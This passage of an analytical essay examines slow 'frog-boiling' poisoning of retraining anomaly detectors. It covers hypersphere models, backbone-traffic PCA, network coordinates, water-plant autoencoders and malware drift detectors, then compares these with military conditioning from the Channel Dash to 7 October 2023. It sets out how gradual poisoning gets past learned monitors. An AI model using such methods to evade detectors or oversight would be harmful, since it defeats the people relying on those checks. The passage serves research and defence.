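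In the main experiment, the detector learned from 250 ordinary requests, with the radius set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. For each new request, it discarded the most similar stored one, which is the hardest rule for an attacker to overcome. The attacker supplied all the new data. For one attack from each class, Kloft and Laskov generated a series of requests that the detector accepted, continuing until it accepted the attack itself. Depending on the attack, the number of replacements needed was 2% to 35% of the original training set size, or roughly 5 to 88 requests.

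The centre moved about half as fast as D = i/n predicts. Kloft and Laskov attribute this to the approximations they had to make, because the mathematically best step does not always correspond to a request that anyone could send. A military unit would face a similar restriction, since it can't vary its fuel use, radio traffic and vehicle movements independently.

The attacks succeeded quickly partly because they started close to the boundary. In a second experiment with 1,000 training requests, the typical attack in each class lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the sphere. At these distances, unlimited memory and a fixed window give almost the same result. Even for the most distant class, by the formulas, the attacker would need to inject points equal to about 20% of the original data with unlimited memory and 18% with a fixed window.

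Kloft and Laskov used these distances to calculate each class's critical traffic ratio, the smallest share of the traffic that would let the attack succeed. The ratios ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, although they round the range to 5–20% in their text. They then simulated attacks on the most distant and nearest classes. For the most distant, with a predicted ratio of 15.2%, the attack succeeded with a 16% share and failed with 14%. For the nearest, with a predicted ratio of 5.5%, it succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%.

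This close agreement supports the claim that the attacker's share sets a ceiling. Kloft and Laskov note that even 5% of the traffic on a busy site could be very expensive to generate. The depot avoids that expense with an entity baseline because it already supplies all the data. But the experiments tested the formulas only close to the boundary. An activity at D = 2 lies about eleven times as far outside the sphere as the most distant attack tested.

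### What the model assumes

Several of the model's assumptions probably overstate what the group can do. Kloft and Laskov defend the assumption of exact knowledge with a standard principle of computer security, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that an attacker can often eavesdrop on the same traffic the detector learns from. A unit under surveillance knows its own routine well, but it may not know which features the observer records, how long the window is or where the radius lies. Evidence about real groups is needed to determine whether they could come close to what the model requires.

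The model also assumes that the depot can control its weekly count perfectly. The fastest shift requires every observation to land exactly on the edge, but the count varies with a standard deviation of 5. If the depot aimed for the edge, about half its weeks would overshoot and set off an alarm. If it kept its average halfway between the baseline and the edge, the baseline would shift half as fast, and the detector would still flag about one week in ten. A group that wanted no more alarms than usual would have to shift the baseline far more slowly than the formulas allow.

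The fixed radius errs in the other direction. Kloft and Laskov defend it by noting that operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at false alarms, and they warn that if a detector learned its own radius, attackers could target the radius too. If the depot's detector recalculates the standard deviation along with the average, it learns its own radius, and the group could reach A with a smaller displacement than the formulas require.

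The assumption of a single centre matters most for population baselines. A more realistic model would have separate centres for office workers, night workers, delivery drivers and so on, and would compare each observation with the nearest centre. The group's ceiling would then depend on its share of the data around that centre. A unit that supplies 0.1% of a city's journeys might supply 30% of those between two and four in the morning, which would raise its ceiling there from 0.001 radii to 0.43. Kloft and Laskov extend their results to more complicated boundaries using kernel functions, which measure similarity in a transformed space. This doesn't remove the problem, because their formulas still use the group's share of all the data.

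Finally, the low ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) for a population baseline holds only if innocent observations are independent and stay centred on c₀. People respond to the same events, and sometimes to the group itself. If a base becomes busier, its suppliers, taxi drivers and neighbours may become busier too, and their innocent data will move the centre in the same direction. Growth across the whole region would have the same effect with no effort from the group. In both cases the baseline can move past the ceiling.

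## What experiments on slow poisoning found

The formulas for a moving baseline describe a detector with one centre and a fixed radius. Researchers have also tested slow poisoning in small steps against more complicated detectors, beginning with internet traffic monitors in 2008 and positioning systems for computers in 2009. The attacks succeeded in almost all of those early tests. Tests since 2020 on neural networks that monitor industrial plants have had mixed results, and one research group later reversed its finding.

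### Padding the traffic on a backbone network

Rubinstein and colleagues attacked a detector that looks for traffic surges on a backbone network, whose high-capacity links carry internet traffic between cities. A surge may be a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a target with more traffic than it can handle. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. On an ordinary network, a few directions account for most of the variation. The detector kept four as its baseline and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic fell outside them.

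The data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites and 54 links. Each link's average traffic volume was recorded every five minutes, giving 2,016 readings per link each week. The simulated attacker controlled one site and spent a week adding varying amounts of junk traffic to a route from it, planning to flood that route the following week. PCA bases its model of normal traffic on the directions in which traffic varies most, so the relearned baseline treated large swings on the padded route as normal.

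After clean training, the detector missed 4% of floods. Padding that added an average of 4% to the traffic on the route's links doubled that rate, and padding of 10% raised it to 24%. The more effective of the two padding methods depended on how busy the link at the attacker's own site was, so the attacker needed to know something about the traffic there but nothing about the rest of the network. Keeping more than four directions in the baseline gave no protection.

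The slow version spread the padding over three weeks and increased the volume by 5% each week. By the end, the detector missed about half the floods. If each increase builds on the one before, the final week carries about 16% more traffic than a clean week, which is more than the single-week attack used. The higher miss rate therefore reflects the larger amount of padding as well as its slower introduction, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

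The next year, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presented a defence based on robust statistics, which limits the influence of unusual data. Ordinary PCA squares each deviation, so a few large swings can shift the whole baseline. The defence replaced ordinary PCA with a method that gives such swings less weight. The new detector resisted the poisoning and, under attack, had a significantly lower false-alarm rate than the original.

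Robust statistics help when most of the data are clean and the rest stand out, and the depot example suggests where they might fail. If the depot has 40 departures in nine weeks of a ten-week window and 53 in the other, the average rises to 41.3 but the median stays at 40, so a baseline built on the median would ignore the odd week. But if the depot adds one lorry every week, going from 41 to 50, the average and the median both end up at 45.5. On Abilene, the padding affected one route in a network of 12 sites. In an entity baseline under a slow shift, however, every recent week has moved, so there is no clean majority to anchor the median.

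### Small lies about distance

Chan-Tin and colleagues tested the frog-boiling attack on systems already protected against false reports. These systems estimate delays between computers from their positions on the imaginary map described earlier. Every computer regularly contacts others, measures the real delay, reads their claimed positions and moves its own position slightly to fit. An extended version of the 2009 paper covers systems protected by outlier filters, trusted machines and witnesses, and the attack worked against all of them.

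The two outlier filters rejected unusual reports. One compared each report with those from the last 64 rounds, and the other compared it with everything the receiving computer had accepted since it started. A report that failed either test did not change the computer's position or enter the history used for later tests.

Chan-Tin and colleagues ran this system on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, with 200 to 600 machines available. They let it settle for two hours before the malicious machines joined. Each malicious machine first reported a position close to its victim's, then shifted the reported position slightly at every contact towards a point far from all the other machines. The filters accepted these reports and the victim followed them. The history that defined a normal report shifted too, so the next false report looked no more unusual than the last.

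With 5% of machines malicious, the median error in the estimated delays was 0.28 after two hours and 0.57 after fourteen, compared with 0.11 in a network without attackers. An error of 0.57 means an estimate is wrong by 57%. The two-hour figure fits poorly with more detailed results in the same paper. In those, a network with 11% malicious machines showed no visible effect for the first four hours, and more than six hours after they joined, the error was still only 0.25. The fourteen-hour figure has better support, since the detailed results also show an error above 0.5 at about that point with 5% malicious machines. The attack clearly ruined the map, but it probably took closer to half a day than two hours.

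The filters made little difference to a slow attacker. The slow attack on the filtered network reached an error of 0.25. At the same stage on a network without filters, 11% of machines reporting random positions produced an error of 0.23.

Larger steps worked faster, up to a point. The map measures distance in milliseconds of delay, and the attack described above used steps of two milliseconds. Steps of five or ten took effect after two hours instead of four, and steps of ten had raised the error to 0.6 by the sixteenth hour. Steps of 50 or 100 had raised it to only 0.4 by then, and steps of 250 failed, presumably because the filters rejected most of them. Similarly, in the sphere model, the most effective step is the largest one the detector still accepts.

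The second system designated some machines as trusted, 8% of them in this test. These machines exchanged data only with one another, so no malicious machine could influence them, and they used those exchanges to learn how much a machine's error normally varies. The other machines used the resulting settings to reject any report whose error differed too much from the prediction. In simulations, the attackers pushed one group of machines in one direction and the rest in the other. With 20% of machines malicious, a typical machine ended up 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other group as from the centre of its own. The filter flagged very few of the false reports, because it limited the size of each falsehood but not their combined effect. The median error did not change, so an operator who watched only that number would not have noticed the attack.

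Veracity, the third system, gave each machine seven witnesses, which checked its claimed position against their own measured delay to it. A claim passed if at least four witnesses found an error below 40%. Chan-Tin and colleagues attacked it on PlanetLab with 15% of machines malicious, and the two groups drifted until the same ratio reached 3. No false claim failed a check, because even an honest witness could only compare the latest claim with the tolerance, and each false claim's error was small enough to fall within it.

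Most of these attacks distorted the map as a whole, but one variant had a narrower aim, closer to hiding a particular activity. Malicious machines tried to appear as a chosen victim's nearest neighbour, which in a file-sharing network would lead the victim to contact them first. With 11% of machines malicious, they succeeded 41% of the time after about six hours and almost 60% after a day.

These results look severe beside the ceiling Kloft and Laskov derived, which limits an attacker with a 5% share to about a twentieth of a radius. The two results use different measures, so they can't be compared directly, but the gap also exists because the ceiling assumes that innocent observations stay where they were. On the map, an honest computer that had accepted a false position reported its own wrong position to others, so some of the innocent data moved with the attack.

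### A water plant that resisted, and then gave way

The main evidence on the other side comes from industrial control. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short run of sensor readings and then tries to rebuild it. A network trained on normal data rebuilds strange readings less accurately than normal ones, so the rebuilding error can serve as an anomaly score. They set the alarm at an error of 0.2, with the training readings scaled from 0 to 1, and retrained the network on recent data that had raised no alarm.

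The attacker in this experiment knew the network's internal settings, how it learned and when it would retrain. The attacker could also falsify a sensor's readings, but the plant's controller received the same false values as the detector. A typical aim was to report a low level in a full water tank so that the controller would keep filling it. To prepare for this, the attacker fed in milder false readings for the network to learn from. Kravchik and Shabtai tried two ways of choosing these readings. The simpler one moved part of the way from the true readings to the planned ones and took a smaller step if the detector raised an alarm. The other calculated how each candidate reading would change the network after retraining.

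The data came from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They cover eleven days, with 51 measurements every second and 36 attacks in the last four days. Ten of the attacks used false readings from sensors that the network could model well. Neither method could get the network to accept any of these ten attacks at full size.

Most of the planned readings were far outside the range of the training data. In one attack, a water-level sensor showed 1.81 when its highest normal value was 1, and the most extreme attacks, on a flow meter, reached 22.6. Kravchik and Shabtai then tried smaller versions of the attacks, and four went undetected, at sizes between 0.35 and 0.55. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the alarm threshold, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped it. Adding two related sensors to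 the model stopped the other three.

Kravchik and Shabtai attribute the resistance partly to physics. Water levels, flows and pump settings depend on one another, so a false level has to agree with readings that the attacker doesn't control. They also suggest that the network was too small to adapt to a false pattern without spoiling its predictions for true ones.

A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported a very different result with the same kind of network and data from the same plant. Poisoning succeeded for most of the seven attacks tested. The table shows how many poisoning samples the simpler method needed, each a stretch of falsified readings. The last four columns give the number of consecutive readings the network rebuilt at once, not the length of the retraining window.

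| False water-level reading | Alarm threshold | 2 readings | 10 readings | 20 readings | 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 101, raised slowly | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Sensor 101, set high | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Sensor 101, set very low | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |
| Sensor 301, raised to a dangerous level | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Sensor 301, set to a dangerous level | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
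| Sensor 301, lowered slowly | 0.1 | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
| Sensor 401, set low | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |

The simpler method succeeded in 25 of these 28 combinations and the more elaborate one in 20. Attacks usually required more poisoning when the network rebuilt longer runs of readings or the threshold was lower. At the ordinary threshold of 0.2, the two attacks that changed the reading slowly were already so mild that one or two samples were enough.

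Several changes between the two studies could explain the reversal. The later study left out three of the original ten attacks, the ones with the most extreme readings. It also used simulated false readings, because the recordings did not show what the sensors would have read without the attack. Two attacks on the first tank failed in 2020 and succeeded in 2021 with the same four sensors in the model, so the choice of sensors can't be the whole explanation. The data scaling and the training procedure also changed, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

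The later result should count for more on whether slow poisoning can work against such a network at all, because one clear success disproves general resistance. The 2020 result is still useful evidence that extreme readings are hard to hide. On artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that with unlimited time they could get the network to accept almost any target that its design allowed it to represent, but they limited each attempt to 300 rounds. They argue that over a longer period, ordinary drift would undo the poisoning and a human operator would be more likely to notice.

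### When the system reacts to the poison

All the water-plant tests used recorded data, so nothing in the plant could respond to a false reading. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) extended the work to data from two more water systems, where the attacks succeeded in 14 of 16 combinations. They then used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that does respond to false readings and is a standard test for control software. The attacker falsified one sensor to force a safety shutdown elsewhere in the plant.

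Slow poisoning was much harder on a running plant than on a recording. The plant's controllers reacted to each false reading by opening or closing valves, which changed other readings and could set off the detector. The poisoning could also shut the plant down before the planned attack. In one series of tests, a plant that had already been poisoned four times shut down more often, and after smaller false readings, than one that had not been poisoned.

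Kravchik and colleagues trained one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict a shutdown. The second used 518 to 19,537 simulated cases, depending on the attack. With both models, all four of their attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poisoning samples. The detector raised 73 to 349 alerts during an attack without poisoning. After poisoning, it raised none in three of the four attacks, and in the fourth it raised alerts only immediately before the shutdown, too late to be of use.

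The same study used artificial signals to test how much the attacker's knowledge of the network's design mattered. Poison designed for a network that rebuilt short runs of readings usually worked on one that rebuilt longer runs, but rarely the other way round. Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a network with a different architecture. It reduced that network's error on the planned attack by a comparable amount, but not by enough to hide the attack.

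Running two autoencoders together also made the attack harder. One rebuilt 2 readings at a time and the other 22, and either could raise the alarm. For the larger of two attacks on an artificial signal, the attacker needed 8 poisoning samples against the first network alone, 5 against the second alone and 62 against both. For the smaller attack, the numbers were 5, 3 and 12. The test was small, but it suggests that one series of false readings does not easily work against two models at once.

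### When more poison works less well

A recent experiment on malicious software is another example of two models interfering with an attack. Classifiers that recognise malware go out of date as malware changes, so some systems add a drift detector, which picks out unfamiliar files for a person to inspect. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) poisoned both models together. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier accepted a malicious file and the drift detector left it out of the 500 most unfamiliar files.

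The attacker knew a random 10% of the original training data and built substitute models from it. The attacker then added harmless, correctly labelled files, each carrying a hidden trigger, to the victim's training data. If the poisoning worked, the retrained classifier would accept malware with the same trigger. Yang and colleagues averaged each result over 30 runs on two collections of software, one of them Android apps.

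Adding more poisoned files could lower the attack's overall success rate. The drift detector also used an autoencoder, so it had to compress every file and then rebuild it. The space near the centre of the harmless files was too small to keep many different poisoned files distinct, so as their number grew, the network learned to place files with the trigger further away. The system then flagged more of the malware with the trigger as unfamiliar and sent it to a person. The effect was clearest on the Android apps, which had nearly 17,000 features to fit into the same small space.

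The drift detector had also retrained on the poisoned files, so the protection came from giving the second model a different task from the first, not from keeping its training data clean. But Yang and colleagues studied trigger poisoning, which depends on a distinctive mark that a slow shift doesn't have. Their result gives reason to doubt that more poisoning always helps the attacker, but it doesn't measure how well a drift detector would resist a gradual change.

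### From network traffic to human routine

None of these experiments used records of where people went or whom they contacted, and the movement benchmarks described earlier mostly test sudden breaks. Electricity theft is probably a closer analogue to the depot. A utility can learn normal consumption from the household's meter, and a thief can make the readings decline slowly. Daisuke Mashima and Alvaro Cárdenas have studied this problem. Like the depot, the household supplies all the data for its own baseline, but the depot does so with real lorries rather than false readings.

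Detectors that monitor human routine should have the same weakness, because every successful slow attack described here relied on a detector that relearned from changes it had accepted, whatever kind of data it monitored.

The attack speeds in these experiments don't apply to a detector that gets one observation a day or a week. Fourteen hours on PlanetLab contained 5,040 update intervals. The same number would take almost 14 years at one observation a day and about 97 years at one a week. An operator might well retrain every week, but that wouldn't make the three-week result on backbone traffic comparable, because each of those weeks supplied 2,016 readings and the depot supplies one. A system that recorded every vehicle would gather data faster, but successive departures from one depot depend on the same orders, so they provide less information than the same number of independent observations.

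Most of the attackers also had information that a unit under surveillance would lack. Kravchik and colleagues could test each step on a copy of the detector before using it. In the coordinate system, a malicious machine could query its victim's current position. A depot commander doesn't normally learn whether last week's departures raised an alert. The 70 failed transfers between network designs suggest that lacking such information could greatly hinder an attacker. But the attackers in those tests wanted a precise result from a limited number of samples, and a patient group could make up for some of its ignorance by taking smaller steps.

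The chemical plant shows another difficulty, that systems react to preparation. Suppliers, neighbours and other forces may respond to a busier depot, and a unit can't rehearse their responses in thousands of simulations. Some reactions could draw attention to the change even if the detector accepted every weekly total.

Related sensors exposed false readings in the 2020 water-plant study, but they may help less against real activity. A depot that sends out more lorries also uses more fuel and sends more messages, so its records would still agree as the baseline shifted. Consistency checks might still catch the operation itself if it combined familiar quantities in an unfamiliar way, such as 60 departures in a week when only a few of the lorries came back.

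## Military deceptions that relied on repetition, 1942 to 1998

The slow attacks on coordinate systems and water plants fooled software. Human observers also judge what is normal by what they have seen recently, and armed forces have tried to exploit this. Writers on deception use the term conditioning for repeating an activity without consequence until observers get used to it. Four well-known cases are German radar jamming in 1942, Warsaw Pact exercises in 1968, Egyptian exercises in 1973 and work at an Indian nuclear test site before 1998. Only the jamming comes close to the frog-boiling model, and even there the evidence is mixed.

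### Conditioning and the cry-wolf effect

*Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a study consultants wrote for the CIA around 1980, attributes conditioning to a limit of human perception. People often miss small changes in what they are watching, even when the changes add up to a large one. The frog-boiling attack is very similar, but its target is an anomaly detector instead of a person.

The cry-wolf effect is different because it weakens belief in warnings. Each alarm that comes to nothing makes the next one less credible, whether or not the danger has changed. Grabo, who specialised in strategic warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, wrote *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. She gives the North Korean invasion of June 1950 as an example. For at least a year before the invasion, about one report a month claimed that North Korea would attack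 on a particular date. When one arrived for June, analysts gave it no more weight than the others.

Grabo doesn't blame them for that, since the reports came from sources of uncertain reliability. She thinks the deeper problem was that few people expected an attack, so the United States had collected little intelligence on North Korea, and analysts mistook the final preparations for exercises. North Korean or Soviet intelligence may have planted some or all of the earlier reports, but she says we can never know.

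A missed date should lower belief in an attack but not rule it out, because real attacks are often delayed. Grabo cites figures that Barton Whaley compiled in 1969 on 162 operations with a set date. About 44% started late, 5% early and 51% on time. Suppose an observer puts the chance that an attack is planned for a certain day at 50%. If the day passes quietly, that chance should fall to about 31%, because 44% of genuine attacks would also have missed the date. A second quiet date should lower it to 16%, and a fifth to about 2%, if the delays are independent.

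So some loss of belief is reasonable, and an observer who calculates correctly can still be surprised. But the calculation uses only the dates. If the attacking forces are still in position after the date has passed, that is separate evidence and should keep the estimate higher than the dates alone would suggest.

### Jamming before the Channel Dash

In February 1942 the German battlecruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* left Brest, in western France, and sailed home through the English Channel. Britain was watching for them with patrol aircraft and coastal radar stations. The Germans planned to jam the radar by masking its echoes with radio noise, but a sudden burst of noise would have alerted the British.

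*'Executive Fuller!'*, Byford's article in a Royal Air Force journal, describes how General Martini, the German air force's director of communications, gradually made the jamming longer and stronger over two weeks so that British operators would get used to it. Some watch officers found the noise suspicious, but their colleagues called them "scaremongers".

The British official naval history supports part of this account. Its chapter *Coastal Warfare* records that the Germans had been jamming the stations on and off for some weeks. When the jamming resumed at about 9.20 on the morning of 12 February, the British saw no particular significance in it until it became continuous an hour later. *Why 'Scharnhorst' and 'Gneisenau' Escaped* (McMurtrie, 1946), a summary of the official enquiry, puts the delay at about two hours. The operators had apparently come to treat intermittent jamming as normal,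 but they still noticed continuous jamming.

German aircraft had become routine as well. Between 8.25 and 10.00 that morning, radar showed aircraft north of Le Havre, but such plots were common and nobody realised what these meant. Byford reports that the Germans had flown 450 sorties between 22 January and 10 February to rehearse the fighter escort. The flights may also have conditioned the British, though he doesn't suggest that the Germans intended this.

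Other signs didn't fit the routine. On 2 February the Admiralty had predicted that the ships would probably come up the Channel, escorted by destroyers and fighters. On the morning itself, a new type of radar near Dover held a solid plot of something moving north-east at 25 knots. According to an RAF account, the British at first identified it as air-sea rescue aircraft, although 25 knots (about 46 kilometres an hour) is far too slow for an ordinary aeroplane.

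Conditioning explains only a small part of the escape. The ships had left Brest at 10.45 the previous evening, so they had been at sea for more than ten hours when the jamming began. They got that far largely because the radar failed on two British patrol aircraft. One crew returned to base and changed aircraft, leaving a gap in the watch, and no aircraft replaced the other. Spitfire pilots flew over the ships at 10.42 that morning. The jamming therefore gave the Germans an hour or two out of about twelve. McMurtrie also reports that the enquiry doubted whether the available forces could have crippled the ships even if the British had known of their departure at once.

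The jamming may not have risen gradually, either. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* describes an increase over three days and Byford describes one over two weeks, but the official history mentions only intermittent jamming. According to German planning papers, the naval command in the west warned on 5 February that the British recognised every use of jamming immediately, and asked for the jamming to start abruptly once the ships were off Fécamp, on the French coast. The air force could have been raising the background level in the meantime. But the navy also expected about ten new jamming transmitters on the coast by mid-February, and trials of new equipment would have produced intermittent noise without any plan to condition the operators.

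### Exercises around Czechoslovakia

In the summer of 1968 Western intelligence watched Soviet and allied troops gather around Czechoslovakia, whose reforms had alarmed Moscow. The Soviet Union announced a series of exercises in July and August. Exercises were common in the region, and one in June had already brought Soviet troops into Czechoslovakia. Grabo says that the July and August exercises were not genuine, and that the only activity under way was the mobilisation and deployment for the invasion. The announcements offered an innocent explanation for movements that were too large to hide.

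Western analysts had known for years that the Soviet Union might use exercises as cover for deployments, yet Grabo judges that the cover story still had some success. By about 1 August the deployments looked largely complete, and US intelligence concluded that the troops were ready to invade. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders then reached a shaky political agreement, and US assessments almost immediately began to place less stress on a possible invasion, although the forces were still there and their readiness was increasing.

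Supplies kept moving and the Soviet high command inspected the forward troops, which fitted poorly with the idea that the crisis had ended. Analysts reported that the troops were capable of invading but put off judging whether they would, apparently because they expected clearer evidence if an invasion was close. The troops crossed the border shortly before midnight on 20 August.

The build-up came in steps large enough to notice. Analysts saw it and understood what it could do, but they became less worried as it stayed in place for three weeks without an attack, much as they would have after a false alarm.

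### Egypt before October 1973

Israeli soldiers could watch the Egyptian army exercise regularly across the Suez Canal. During 1973, Egypt repeatedly called up reservists and released them. In the spring it also moved forces forward while President Anwar Sadat threatened war. Israel's chief of staff ordered a partial mobilisation, although the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought an attack unlikely. The mobilisation cost Israel money, and when no attack came, Zeira's reputation grew.

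On 1 October Egypt began another large exercise, Tahrir 41. Three days later it announced that it was releasing some of the reservists it had just called up. On 6 October it attacked across the canal while Syria attacked on the Golan Heights.

The exercise could explain the Egyptian troops near the canal, but not why Syria was massing its army at the same time or why the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of both countries, starting on 4 October. Israeli aerial photographs taken that day showed an exceptional concentration of forces on the Egyptian side. A junior intelligence officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, had already written that the exercise might be cover for a crossing, but his superior didn't pass the assessment on.

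Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. People later called this assumption "the concept". The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, put much of the blame on it. Analysts who held this belief had a reason to treat each new sign of war as part of the exercise, and the spring alert, which had ended without war, seemed to confirm the belief.

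American analysts made a similar mistake. They noticed that the exercise looked somewhat larger and more realistic than earlier ones, but judged that Egypt wasn't preparing to attack. The US intelligence community's post-mortem, completed that December, found that the information collected beforehand had been enough to prompt a warning.

### Work at Pokhran

In late 1995, American analysts detected preparations for a nuclear test in satellite photographs of Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador confronted the Indian government. This stopped the test, but it also gave India an idea of what the satellites could reveal. Engineers kept maintaining the test shafts over the following years, so some activity at the site was normal.

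India exploded three devices at its Pokhran test site on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May, and American intelligence gave no warning of the first tests. Indian accounts published afterwards describe engineers working mainly at night and returning their machines to the same places before morning. If those accounts are right, much of the deception was evasion, because the engineers made the new work fit the analysts' existing picture of the site.

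The most important sign outside the routine was the Bharatiya Janata Party's promise in its election manifesto to exercise the option to introduce nuclear weapons. The party had come to power in March. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, found that intelligence analysts and policymakers had assumed the new government would weigh the matter as Americans would. They expected the likely sanctions to deter the government and treated the promise as campaign talk.

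### Small steps and full-scale repetition

In the frog-boiling model, the detector accepts each small step. Egypt's exercises and the Soviet build-up, by contrast, were large from the start. Observers noticed them each time, but their interpretation of what they saw changed.

This difference matters for software. If the depot sends out 60 lorries in some weeks, its detector can learn to accept them only if flagged weeks enter the baseline. With the radius still at 13, a ten-week window containing four such weeks and six ordinary weeks of 40 will have an average of 48 and an upper limit of 61. The first four weeks of 60 will therefore each raise an alarm, and the next will pass.

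If nothing bad follows the first four alarms, an analyst may ignore the fifth even if the detector hasn't changed. Full-scale repetition can therefore defeat a system with a fixed baseline. It can also affect the baseline if analysts' dismissals become training data.

A repeated exercise may be more convincing than a slow rise in activity to an analyst who has to explain a single event, because the exercise has a name, a schedule and a history of ending peacefully. But it draws attention every time, and the other side may respond by preparing for war, as Israel did when it mobilised in the spring of 1973.

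### Selection and hindsight

Historians study these episodes because the surprise succeeded, so the episodes can't show how often conditioning works. An estimate would also need to include failed attempts and exercises that no attack followed. During the Cold War, NATO and the Warsaw Pact both held exercises that the other side claimed might be cover for an attack, and nearly all of them ended without one. An analyst who dismissed every exercise would have been right almost every time, but would have missed the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

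Grabo reports Whaley's conclusion that deception almost always succeeds, however experienced the victim. But she also explains that governments guard deception plans more closely than almost any other secret, and that most of what we know about them comes from participants' memoirs and declassified records. Participants are less likely to describe failed or abandoned plans in their memoirs, which would make the success rate look higher than it was.

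The cases also don't sort cleanly into successes and failures. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum. In 1942 the Admiralty predicted the right route but expected the ships to pass Dover in the dark. In 1968 US intelligence correctly described what the Soviet forces could do but did not say that they would do it. Counting both simply as failures would hide the fact that repetition affected only part of the warning process.

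The other problem is that people often infer after the event that the deceiver meant to condition the observer. Sadat later described his threats in spring 1973 as part of a deception, but he may have considered attacking then and postponed it. The work at Pokhran kept the shafts usable, regardless of its effect on American expectations. In 1942 the Germans certainly meant to blind the radar, but there is weaker evidence that they deliberately accustomed its operators to noise.

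One of Grabo's clearest examples of the cry-wolf effect was probably accidental. Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on western Europe 29 times between November 1939 and May 1940. According to Whaley's figures, weather and administrative problems are the most common reasons for delaying an attack. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date. His warnings were accurate, but the plans kept changing, and the Dutch lost confidence in the warnings. When Oster gave them a week's notice of the final date, 10 May, they did not put their forces on alert.

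### When repetition did not dull the watcher

Belgium also received numerous warnings during those months, and it put its forces on general alert before the German attack. The French had been through several false alarms and seem to have ignored their own intelligence service's firm warning on 9 May. The three neighbours faced the same attacker and a similar run of postponements, yet one of them still acted. Their sources and military positions differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that repeated false alarms don't always stop people from responding. The alert didn't save Belgium from defeat, so a study of military outcomes alone would miss it.

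In northern Laos, North Vietnamese forces usually attacked in the dry season, between November and May, to regain ground they had lost during the rains. In October 1969 US analysts saw troops moving towards the Plain of Jars unusually early and forecast a major offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because their readers had begun to question a warning that had not come true, although the analysts still expected an offensive. They renewed the forecast in mid-January when the preparations intensified, and the offensive came in mid-February.

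When the build-up began again in October 1971, the analysts again forecast major attacks, but this time they mostly avoided calling them imminent. Although the offensive began in mid-December with almost no immediate warning, the 1969 experience hadn't made the analysts dismiss the danger. One likely reason is that a build-up in Laos usually led to fighting, whereas an exercise on the Suez Canal had usually led to nothing.

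Grabo concludes from these cases that analysts should forecast whether an attack is probable and avoid naming a date. A warning without a date can't be proved wrong on a particular day, so it loses less credibility when nothing happens. Its readers may still tire of it, as they did in 1969, and it is harder to act on. Early in 1972 analysts expected a North Vietnamese offensive in South Vietnam some time after mid-February, and it began on 30 March. Grabo considers the forecast essentially right, and says it could have been dangerous to tell commanders in February that they had another six weeks.

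## Routine and warning before October 2023 and around Taiwan

Israel kept the Gaza Strip under constant electronic surveillance before Hamas, the armed group that governed it, attacked on 7 October 2023. Taiwan counts the Chinese military aircraft and ships around it every day. Both cases are closer than the older ones to the conditions in which a pattern-of-life detector works. Israeli officials saw several signs of the attack and judged them by what similar signs had meant before. China has not attacked Taiwan, but commanders worry that years of heavy activity have made the start of an attack harder to recognise.

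### The night before the Hamas attack

The attack began at 6.29 am. About 5,500 attackers crossed into Israel through 114 breaches in the fence, according to military findings summarised in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. The Israeli military published a 19-page account of its mistakes in February 2025, and Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, published a summary of its own inquiry a few days later.

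The clearest sign was that Hamas fighters in Gaza were switching on SIM cards that worked on Israeli networks. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Shin Bet counted 45 of these cards between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. At 9 p.m. on 6 October, the head of Israel's Southern Command and the intelligence officer of the division guarding Gaza learned of the first wave of activations. Intelligence officials reassured commanders over the next two and a half hours that the same thing had happened many times before, according to a timeline in The Jerusalem Post.

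At 3.03 a.m. Shin Bet told the other security branches that several Hamas brigades were activating their phones and that this, together with other signs, could point to an attack. At 4.30 Shin Bet's chief briefed his deputies, and a team went south to prepare for a possible infiltration, but it was far too small for the attack that followed.

Military investigators counted five warning signs on the night before Hamas's invasion, including suspicious movements among its rocket forces. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officials found a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened in the previous weeks, months or years. They also had reason to think Hamas was nervous, because leaks from a cabinet meeting the week before had suggested that Israel was considering killing Hamas's leaders. Nobody declared even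 the lowest level of intelligence alert, and Southern Command planned to increase aerial surveillance the next day.

### What the earlier activations had taught

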